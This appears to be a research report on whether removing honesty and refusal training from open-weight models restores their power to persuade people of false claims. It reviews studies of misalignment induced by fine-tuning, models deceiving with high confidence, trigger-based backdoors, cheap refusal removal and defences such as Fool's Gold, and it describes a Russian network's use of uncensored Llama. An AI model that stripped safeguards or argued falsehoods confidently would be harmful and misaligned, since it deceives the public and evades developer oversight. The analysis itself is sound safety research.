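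In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The fine-tuned models gave similarly wrong answers to new questions, but still assigned a higher probability to the true answer when choosing from a list. However, the more wrong the training answers were, the harder it became to distinguish such answers from true ones with a truth probe, so fine-tuning had changed something in the models' internal representations.

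The conflict between what a model represents as true and what it is trained to say may cause some of the harm. Models trained on wrong mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time when the errors were mildest and over 60% of the time when they were worst. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained models on single false facts and found that the models that still represented the true fact most strongly became the most misaligned (a correlation of 0.96 across facts). When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, most models came to represent it as true, and misalignment was lower for 11 of the 12 facts.

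Training a model to say what it believes gives no protection once the model represents a falsehood as true. MASK would not count its assertion of that falsehood as a lie either. Someone who wanted a model to assert one particular falsehood could, at least in principle, make the model believe it without reducing the model's honesty.

Emergent misalignment can also shift beliefs about some subjects. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, such as a Darwin who accepts the luminiferous aether. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, the characters' false beliefs moved by only 0.05. Fine-tuning on bad advice moved statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. Neutral facts did not move, so the model could still distinguish true from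 false in general, but the shift affected atrocity denial, a kind of claim for which persuasion matters.

Two papers reach different conclusions about whether this training rotates a model's internal directions for truth and honesty. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth direction had rotated considerably, with a cosine of about 0.58 between old and new (1 would mean no rotation). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* concludes that the honesty direction had not rotated, because pushing the misaligned Llama along the original model's honesty direction raised its MASK score from 46.2 to as much as 79.4, compared with 56.3 for the original model. The two papers measured different directions, so both may be right. Steering could also work despite some rotation, since with a cosine of 0.58, a push along the old direction moves the model 58%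 as far along the new one.

### Whether a less honest model persuades better

None of these experiments tested whether a model that lies more also persuades more people of false claims, because none had human listeners who reported their beliefs.

There are reasons to expect some effect on persuasion. GPT-4o became about 7.4 points less persuasive for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to be truthful, so a model that would otherwise hold back becomes somewhat more persuasive when it is free to lie. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones. Bad training data may also make a model less likely to back down. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged false claims that they had inserted as the models' own, the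 misaligned Llama stood by them 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing versions. A persuader that doesn't immediately back down is more likely to win over a listener who raises an objection. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that overconfidence was among the traits that increased most in their models' internal activity.

A rough calculation suggests that the gain could be modest. Llama's disinformation score fell from 42.4 to 28.8 with 100 bad examples, so the share of lies rose by 13.6 percentage points. Suppose that each additional lie is as persuasive as one of GPT-4o's conspiracy conversations, worth about 12 points of belief change, and replaces an answer that would have moved nobody:

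0.136 × 12 ≈ 1.6 points

If each one instead replaces a rebuttal that would have lowered belief by 14 points, the gain is 0.136 × 26, or about 3.5 points. Both figures are probably too high, because Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than GPT-4o. The comparison between stripped and standard GPT-4o had a margin of error of about two points, so an experiment of that size could easily miss the smaller effect.

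The calculation also assumes that the new lies are convincing, and there is little reason to think so. In the examples from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the mildest wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most wrong has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. A model that learns to answer like that is less honest, but nobody will believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly says that just training a model to lie more may increase simple deception but not complex deception. Kowal and colleagues took care to keep the quality of stripped GPT-4o's answers high, but the researchers who trained models on wrong answers had no reason to do that.

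The simulated house sales and the conspiracy experiments also weaken the link, since in both of them honesty and persuasiveness could vary separately.

My best guess would be that bad data restores willingness to assert false claims more reliably than it restores skill at arguing for them.

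## Training a model to persuade once accuracy is not required

Stripping out honesty training doesn't obviously teach a model to argue, so it may only make the model as persuasive as it would have been without that training. Training a model directly to persuade can take it above that level. In the largest experiment on the subject, this made a small open model about 50% more persuasive, which made it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The experiment tested political opinions, though, and the gain might be quite different for false factual claims.

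### Persuasion on 707 political issues

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults talk to one of 19 language models. Across three studies, 42,357 people took part, many of them more than once, so the reported total is 76,977 participants. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 positions, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

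Participants rated the position on three questions, each from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, so it excludes any change caused by being asked twice. The conspiracy experiments had no control group and measured belief in a claim instead of support for a policy, so their 12 to 14 points are not directly comparable with the figures here.

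Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36–42% of the initial shift. The conspiracy experiments could not include such a follow-up.

### What persuasion training added

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion training. Fine-tuning on unusually persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points to the open models, which could easily be chance. The other method trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply will be, and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the open models' starting level of about 7.3.

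| Model | Effect without the reward model | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The last two rows come from a later study. The reward model added an average of about 0.6 points across all the closed models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

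The rise from 5.9 to 9.0 is the source of the paper's headline figure, that training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make even tiny, easily obtained models as persuasive as the largest proprietary systems. This holds for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-4o were still two to three points more persuasive.

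The reward model that chose each of the small model's replies was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a large proprietary model. Fine-tuning the small model's own weights had a much smaller effect (5.9 to 6.7). The experiment shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can write replies that match GPT-4o's if another model selects them, but not that it could do this alone on a laptop.

### The untrained level

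The Llama models in this experiment had no developer honesty training to strip. Hackenburg and colleagues started from base models and taught them to hold ordinary conversations, using examples with refusals removed. The 5.9 and 7.6 points are therefore reasonable estimates of how persuasive an unconstrained model is before it is trained to persuade. The reward model raised both figures, so restoring the persuasiveness a model had before honesty training would not make it as persuasive as it could be.

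A model may even be less persuasive without its developer's training than with it. The study included both Alibaba's finished Qwen1.5-72B chat model and the base model with the researchers' own conversation training. The finished model was more persuasive (8.7 points against 6.3, with non-overlapping confidence intervals), and more of its claims were accurate (82% against 74%).

This is the closest the study comes to comparing a model with and without its developer's restraints, and the version with Alibaba's post-training did better on both counts. It is unclear how much of that training concerned honesty, and an honest model has little reason to hold back when arguing for a political opinion. But post-training also makes a model better at conversation, so removing all of it to get rid of the honesty could make the model less persuasive.

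OpenAI's ordinary updates to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness about as much as training for persuasion did. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training because the two versions were thought to be the same size. The share of claims rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version.

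### Why more claims persuade

The prompts in the study told the models to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting as many facts as possible. Asking for facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple prompt, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

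Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuade mainly by supplying many checkable claims that seem to support their case. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across the study, and 75% among models with their developers' post-training. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be much weaker. The pattern held when they replaced claim counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

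They also predicted that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders, because no person can produce relevant facts as quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this on social and political issues against competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. The text format probably favours the AI, since debating champions are more used to speaking than typing.

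### What happened to accuracy

Most of the models' claims were accurate. A web-searching model scored each of 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. On a sample of messages, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

According to the paper's abstract, the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy". The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 percentage points in the open models and by no detectable amount in the closed ones, even in the study where the closed models became slightly more persuasive. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but made the models little or no more persuasive.

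Asking for facts did much more damage. The differences below compare the fact-heavy prompt with all the other prompts in the third study:

| Model | Extra claims per conversation | Change in share of accurate claims | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | +8 | −5 points | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | +14 | −10 points | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | +18 | −16 points | +3.5 |
| Grok 3 | +22 | −28 points | +2.8 |

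A model that has to come up with 25 facts about bus fares probably runs out of ones it knows and starts guessing. The table also shows that more claims don't always persuade better. Grok 3 added the most claims and lost the most accuracy, but GPT-4.5 gained nearly twice as much persuasion from fewer, better claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, versus 5.6 claims overall, 16% of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about one per conversation to seven, but accurate claims also rose, from about five to sixteen.

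### Whether the inaccuracy did the persuading

A trade-off between persuasion and accuracy could arise because false claims persuade better, or because both follow from making more claims. The study favours the second explanation. Across its experimental conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasion varied with the total number of claims and with the number of inaccurate ones. In the third study, each extra claim went with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and an inaccurate claim was worth 0.30 points less than an accurate one:

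0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points for each additional inaccurate claim

Accurate claims seemed to aid persuasion, and inaccurate ones added almost nothing. None of the studies found that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones. But the studies compared models and prompts, and a model that makes many errors may be unpersuasive for other reasons.

The more direct test compared Llama 3.1 405B under an instruction to use fabricated information with the same model under the ordinary fact-heavy prompt. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower with the fabrication instruction, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +0.3. However, the instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about how a large increase in lying would affect persuasion.

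### Opinions and false claims

By contrast, Costello and colleagues' truth instruction made GPT-4o less than half as persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories. The difference is most likely due to the subject. Whether the UK should reach net zero by 2050 is partly a question of values, and many accurate facts support each side, so a model can argue either one without asserting anything it represents as false. Fewer accurate facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked, so a model that sticks to them has less evidence to offer.

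If so, a political experiment underestimates how much persuasiveness honesty training can remove, and how much stripping that training might recover. The finding that inaccurate claims add nothing may also not hold when a model argues for a false factual claim, because the alternative to an inaccurate statement may then be a weaker argument or none, while on a political issue a true statement would mostly have worked as well.

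Only the results about skill seem likely to carry over. A model that has learned to fill its replies with relevant claims should be able to do the same for a false conclusion, using invented claims or misleading true ones. Listeners offer limited protection, since true answers had only a small advantage in the trivia experiments unless listeners were already confident. But Hackenburg's study did not measure persuasion for claims that the models represented as false, and its fact-checks measured accuracy rather than honesty.

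### Confidence in deceptive answers

A model could also become more convincing by sounding more confident. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate each of their answers on belief (how likely it is to be correct) and commitment (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). The two ratings should mostly agree for an honest speaker, but a liar can firmly defend a claim they think is unlikely to be true.

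The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 734 items from three benchmarks, including MASK. They prompted the models to give correct or incorrect answers, either plainly or persuasively. Another model classified each response as deceptive or not, based on the reasoning and the answer.

When models were prompted to give a false answer, their average belief in it was at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their commitment to it ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. Asking them to make the falsehood seem honest raised commitment in eight of nine comparisons and hardly changed belief. Adding an instruction to express maximum certainty raised commitment in all nine. On one benchmark, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while its belief stayed below 0.1. That instruction also told the models to report high confidence, so some of the increase may come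 from the models doing as they were told.

The results were less clear when the prompt did not ask for a falsehood. On MASK, asking Qwen for a persuasive answer raised its commitment to its deceptive answers by 0.11, but its belief in them also rose by 0.12, and it became more committed to its non-deceptive answers too. Persuasive prompting on MASK seems to have made the model more confident in general.

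Asad and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen to prefer unethical choices. The training examples contained no instruction to deceive and no confidence ratings. On the two benchmarks it was not trained on, commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1 with a neutral prompt, while belief barely moved. The share of these answers with very high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on the other. The fine-tuned model still labelled its deceptive answers as deceptive at least 95% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations, although belief here was measured only through the model's own reports.

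Training can also make the two ratings agree on a falsehood. Other researchers had trained models to answer factual questions wrongly whenever a harmless trigger appeared, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their belief in their false answers at about 0.85 on average. Low reported belief was otherwise a fairly good sign of deception, but it could not be used to detect these answers.

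To test whether commitment matters to readers, Asad and colleagues showed student volunteers two deceptive answers to the same prompt, without the commitment ratings. In 78% of comparisons, the students said they would be more likely to follow the answer to which the model was more committed. Both answers were deceptive, so this doesn't show that readers preferred deception to honesty. It also doesn't show that a confident tone persuaded them. The commitment question asked the model to consider how coherent and persuasive its answer was, so the model may just have been good at telling which of its arguments was better. The students also didn't rate their beliefs before and after reading, so the study didn't measure whether the answers changed them.

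### One model, measured three times

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in people but did not test models stripped of honesty training. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned a model towards misconduct but did not measure belief change. Neither study measured an honesty-trained model's persuasiveness before stripping, after stripping and again after persuasion training.

The middle measurement is important because the recovery fraction includes both restored persuasion and new skill. In the invented example at the start, honesty training lowered a model's effect from 12 points to 4, and stripping raised it to 10, a recovery of 0.75. If persuasion training then added 3 points, about what it added to the small Llama, the effect would be 13 and the fraction would be (13 − 4) / (12 − 4), or about 1.1. Someone who measured only the first and last models would conclude that stripping had restored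 everything, when a third of the gain came from persuasion training.

Persuasion training might not add 3 points to a frontier model stripped of its honesty training, since the closed models in Hackenburg's study gained much less than the open ones. It might also do little for a model that still has its honesty training. A reward model can only select from the replies the model generates, so if a model like GPT-5.2 generates only rebuttals of a false claim, the reward model can only select the most persuasive rebuttal.

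## The cost of removal and the defences against it

Someone who wants to use a model to persuade people of false claims first needs one that will argue for those claims. Getting an open-weight model to do so can cost very little if refusal is the only obstacle. Researchers have looked for ways to make this harder, but the defences that hold up best restrict access to dangerous technical knowledge, and false persuasion requires little of it.

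### What removing refusal costs

In 2024, removing refusal from a model with 70 billion parameters cost under $5 in computing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt undid the safety behaviour of 15 open-weight models. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that altered public copies of nearly every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release.

These are all costs of removing refusal. Nobody seems to have measured the cost of restoring persuasion for false claims, which could be very different. The two should be about the same for a model that refuses but would otherwise argue well. For a model that argues the other side, as GPT-5.2 did, removing refusal might restore very little persuasion. Some models' honesty scores fall when only about 1% of their training data is bad, but that doesn't measure the cost of restoring persuasion either.

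The effort needed to restore persuasion is also much harder to measure. Anyone who strips a model can check within minutes whether it still refuses requests, but testing whether it persuades better requires listeners, and about 1,900 weren't enough to settle the question for GPT-4o.

Even for dangerous requests, a low refusal rate can be misleading. Russinovich found that some edits stop a model from refusing without getting it to give useful harmful answers, so he counted a model as stripped only if tests showed that it did both.

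### Why undoing may be cheaper than training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation for why so little data can undo extensive training. They propose that models are "elastic", meaning that after further fine-tuning, a model tends to return towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because it learned that behaviour from far more data.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well, so compression measures how closely the model fits each dataset it has learned from. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set and a much smaller alignment set, and someone then fine-tunes it on a little unrelated data. The model's fit to both earlier sets gets worse, but by different amounts:

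size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same for both

If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the model loses its fit to the alignment set roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The result gives only the order of magnitude of this difference.

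They tested two consequences of this idea. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved copies at three stages. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating earlier copies was easier, with a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Nine of these used TruthfulQA, where the losses differed by 0.0002 to 0.06.

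The result of 27 out of 27 is weaker support for the idea than it seems. A later copy has already passed through the earlier stage, so it might return there easily regardless of the datasets' sizes.

The second experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. Their higher starting point could explain why they declined faster, but not why they ended up worse. The effect was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

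The theory has important gaps. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and the experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues also did not track elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, because that would have cost too much.

Elasticity would better explain why models lose honesty easily than why they regain persuasive skill. Pretraining text contains plenty of propaganda and sales talk, so a model that reverts towards its pretrained behaviour may be more willing to produce them. But a base model also lacks the conversational skill that post-training adds, so a model that reverted fully might be dishonest but rather poor at persuading.

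### Fool's Gold

Most defences for open-weight models try to make refusal harder to remove, or to erase dangerous knowledge. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, cites evidence that attackers who adapt their fine-tuning can defeat this kind of tamper resistance in general. Fool's Gold instead assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and tries to make the resulting model useless. The stripped model answers dangerous requests fluently and confidently, but gets critical details wrong.

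Russinovich trained each model to give wrong answers while simulating the removal of its refusals. Separate training kept the ordinary model refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones normally. The false answers therefore mostly don't appear until someone removes the model's refusals.

Russinovich showed with Qwen3-14B that a developer can tie a behaviour to the stripped state in this way. He trained the model to begin its answers with a meaningless marker. When he trained it under simulated removal, the chance of the marker appearing was 0.55% before stripping and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it was 78% before and 0.14% after.

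The main tests covered chemical and biological hazards. An answer counted as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. These are the shares of fatally flawed answers after stripping:

| Model | Without Fool's Gold | With Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
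| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |

Of the eight models, all but Qwen3.5-9B passed the test, which required at least 40% of answers to be fatally flawed and the ordinary model to remain safe and useful. In the seven that passed, 51–90% of answers were fatally flawed. But gpt-oss-20b gave many fatally flawed answers even without the defence, so Fool's Gold accounts for less of its 73% than of gemma's 86%.

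Using a language model to judge the answers probably exaggerated the benefit. When Russinovich adjusted the results using a blinded expert's assessments, the estimated gains fell by about half. They remained positive for every passing model included in the expert check.

Asking repeatedly can also defeat the defence. Russinovich compared 64 answers to each request and recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests with Qwen3-14B (8.3%), 6 of 24 with gemma-4-31B (25%) and 15 of 24 with Qwen3.5-27B (62.5%). The samples are small, but the last result means the defence failed to protect Qwen3.5-27B against a patient user.

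Fool's Gold also works less well against someone who has another source of correct information. After further training on another model's answers about dangerous subjects, the stripped Qwen3-14B gave fatally flawed answers 30% of the time, down from 83% in the same test. Training on deliberately false versions of those answers didn't lower that rate.

The defence also does not protect against jailbreaks, which it was not designed to stop. When Russinovich jailbroke the defended Qwen3-14B without altering its weights, 18.6% of its answers were fatally flawed, about the same as the original model's 20%.

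### Why wrong answers don't stop a propagandist

Fool's Gold probably offers little protection against false persuasion, because the defence depends on the user needing a correct answer and a propagandist doesn't need one. A wrong quantity can make a chemical procedure fail, but a wrong date in an article about a faked moon landing makes no difference to a reader who doesn't check it. Gemini 3 Pro persuaded people of conspiracy theories even though most of its supporting claims were false. Russinovich didn't measure whether stripped models changed anyone's beliefs, so this conclusion about Fool's Gold is an inference.

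Russinovich's own results support this, since Fool's Gold made little difference in the persuasion-type categories of two benchmarks of harmful requests. He attributes the small effect to those categories having no procedure to falsify.

The defence may even increase the number of convincing falsehoods. The models were about as good as before at recognising correct answers to questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, so the training seems to have changed their output without erasing their knowledge. In this report's terms, a defended model becomes less honest when someone strips it. Russinovich warns that innocent users of a stripped copy could receive confident falsehoods, and that some of the altered procedures could be more dangerous than the originals.

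The marker experiment suggests that the hidden behaviour needn't be a wrong chemical quantity, so a developer might adapt the idea to persuasion by training a model to argue badly once someone has stripped its honesty training. If the model rebutted the false claim, the user would notice immediately and keep working on the model. A subtly weak argument would be harder to spot, because a propagandist may not be a good judge of what persuades other people. No published test of such a defence seems to exist, and it would have to work even though the attacker could rewrite the weak parts of the argument.

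### Filtering what the model learns

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered pretraining data to keep hazardous biology out of open-weight models. They removed documents that seemed to concern the subject, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

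They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than ten times what earlier defences applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those earlier defences.

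This is a much better result than any refusal-based defence has achieved, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, and say the hazard datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

That obstacle hardly exists for persuasion, because persuasive writing is so common. Persuasion also draws on abilities that a useful model needs, such as explaining an idea clearly, anticipating an objection and judging what a reader already believes. A developer who filtered out everything that teaches those abilities would have little left to train on. This too is an inference, since O'Brien and colleagues did not test persuasion, but they suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies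 such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

A narrower filter could remove documents about particular conspiracy theories. The model would know fewer suggestive facts, such as the 1979 finding of a probable conspiracy to kill Kennedy, and might become worse at misleading people with true statements. But the user can supply the facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the relevant passage came with the question. A model that is free to invent evidence also doesn't need many facts.

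Filtering out falsehoods could also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it, possibly because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model trained without conspiracy theories might likewise be poor at recognising and rebutting them.

### Honesty from pretraining

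If models revert towards what they learned in pretraining, developers could try to make them honest at that stage. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the model scenarios, some about deception and flattery, in which it chose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

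Training on the documents reduced the model's share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On scenarios from sources that had no matching training documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the particular cases it had read about. The benefit persisted after post-training: with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model that had the same post-training but not the extra documents.

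Tice and colleagues report that the effect also persisted through harmless further training. But their method leaves a serious gap for honesty because it did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on wrong answers in one subject made models lie more in others. Picking the better of two written options is also much easier than staying honest through a long argument with a user who wants a falsehood.

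The timing of safety training may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models that started receiving safety data at different points in pretraining. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that had started about a fifth of the way through pretraining were the safest under standard text generation. This result shows how well safety survives ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about deliberate attempts to remove it.

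In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to deliberate removal. They studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, using an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens about a charter that requires dispatchers to share work fairly, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

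When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. The effect was smaller in the reverse experiment, where a model midtrained to seek profit did so 92% of the time, and 46% of the time after 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

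This fits poorly with a simple reading of elasticity, which predicts that the larger dataset should win. The conflicting examples totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens. They probably had so much influence because the other 98% of the fine-tuning data was consistent with either motive, so the only examples that distinguished the two all favoured profit. Midtraining also uses far less data than full pretraining, so honesty built in throughout pretraining might last better.

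In conversation, the model that had switched to profit still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. If honesty behaves the same way, a fine-tuned model could keep saying it values honesty while arguing for claims it represents as false. A developer who asked the model about its values would then learn very little.

The ship task is fictional and doesn't measure honesty, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also cite mixed evidence on midtraining. Its effects survived later reinforcement learning in work at Anthropic, but tended to disappear in work at OpenAI when models learned to reason. Neither result shows whether honesty from pretraining would survive deliberate training to lie. No public experiment seems to have tracked honesty scores through such training, let alone belief change in listeners.

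### Accidental damage and deliberate removal

Some of these methods are more useful against accidents than against attackers. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service may accidentally weaken the model's safety training and will want to repair it, but a propagandist who weakens it deliberately will undo any repair.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a repair for the first case, a small patch that a developer derives once from the original model and can then attach to many fine-tuned versions without retraining them. Across eight variants of a small Llama model, the average safety score was 4.9 points below the original's, and the patch raised it by 8.5 points, to above the original's. For a Qwen model, safety gains more often came with a loss of general ability or less willingness to answer harmless requests.

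Han and Takahashi did not test honesty, but Shi and colleagues' repair restored a model's ability to admit ignorance, which suggests that similar methods could help with some kinds of honesty. Han and Takahashi also don't claim that the patch withstands an attacker who adapts to it or has access to the weights. The patch is detachable, so anyone who doesn't want it can leave it off.

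## Relying on trained truthfulness when the weights are public

A company that runs its own model can add other protections to trained honesty, such as standing instructions and staff who look for misuse. Most of these stop working once the company publishes the weights. Researchers and regulators disagree about how much a developer should rely on the remaining honesty when deciding whether to release a model. The Russian influence network CopyCop, which very likely ran altered open-weight models, is a useful test of both positions, although nobody has shown that those models changed anyone's mind.

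### What a developer gives up

| Protection | Developer runs the model | Someone else runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, such as a demand for accuracy | Developer can add them to every conversation | The operator writes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer controls them | Only if the operator wants them |
| Monitoring | Developer can check logs for misuse | Developer sees only what becomes public |
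| Closing accounts | Possible | No account to close |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends access | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained honesty | In place | In place until someone strips it |
| Gaps left by filtering the training data | In place | In place until someone fills them |

Developers who release a model's weights lose control of its instructions, which may be the most underrated loss. GPT-4o argued almost entirely with true statements when instructed to, but made things up when the prompt allowed it. A developer who tests an open-weight model only with its own careful system prompt will therefore overestimate how honest the model is when other people use it.

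Some controls remain when the weights are public. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor and ban customers, but a banned customer can download the same weights and run them elsewhere. Developers can also restrict use through a licence. Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbid using it to produce disinformation, but they are unlikely to deter a network with support from Russian military intelligence.

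Protections that don't depend on the model still work after its weights are released. Social media companies can remove fake accounts, and investigators can trace websites, which is how they discovered CopyCop's use of AI.

### CopyCop

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, runs fake news websites that attack Ukraine and the governments that support it. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 sites the network set up that year. Some posed as local newspapers, others as political parties or a fact-checking organisation. The security company's analysts think John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

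They also conclude that the network very likely generates text on its own servers with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. Much of the evidence comes from Dougan. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and mentioned an uncensored Llama. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. Footage from his interview with French television showed code for running a model locally. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers.

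The evidence that CopyCop ran some uncensored Llama is much stronger than the evidence for which one. An article from February 2025 contained a stray note from the model giving January 2023 as the end of its knowledge. Recorded Future matched this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a cutoff of March 2023, then named the two most popular uncensored versions as likely candidates. Models often get their own cutoff wrong, so this identification is an educated guess.

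CopyCop used the models mostly to rewrite articles from real news outlets so that its fake sites would look like working newspapers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's original stories or attracted mentions on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

People probably prepared most of the targeted falsehoods. One story accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of paying journalists to attack Donald Trump, and cited a document that was almost certainly forged. Another relied on a video interview with a supposed Mexican cartel member, who claimed that Ukraine was selling American weapons to cartels. But the models rewrote some of the false stories too. An "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack on Ukrainian cities ended with a model-generated note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise.

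Recorded Future says CopyCop stories routinely reach categories three and four of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads, and have previously reached category five. Category three means a story spreads through several communities on several platforms, category four means it reaches mainstream media, and category five means celebrities repeat it. None of these categories measures whether the stories changed people's beliefs.

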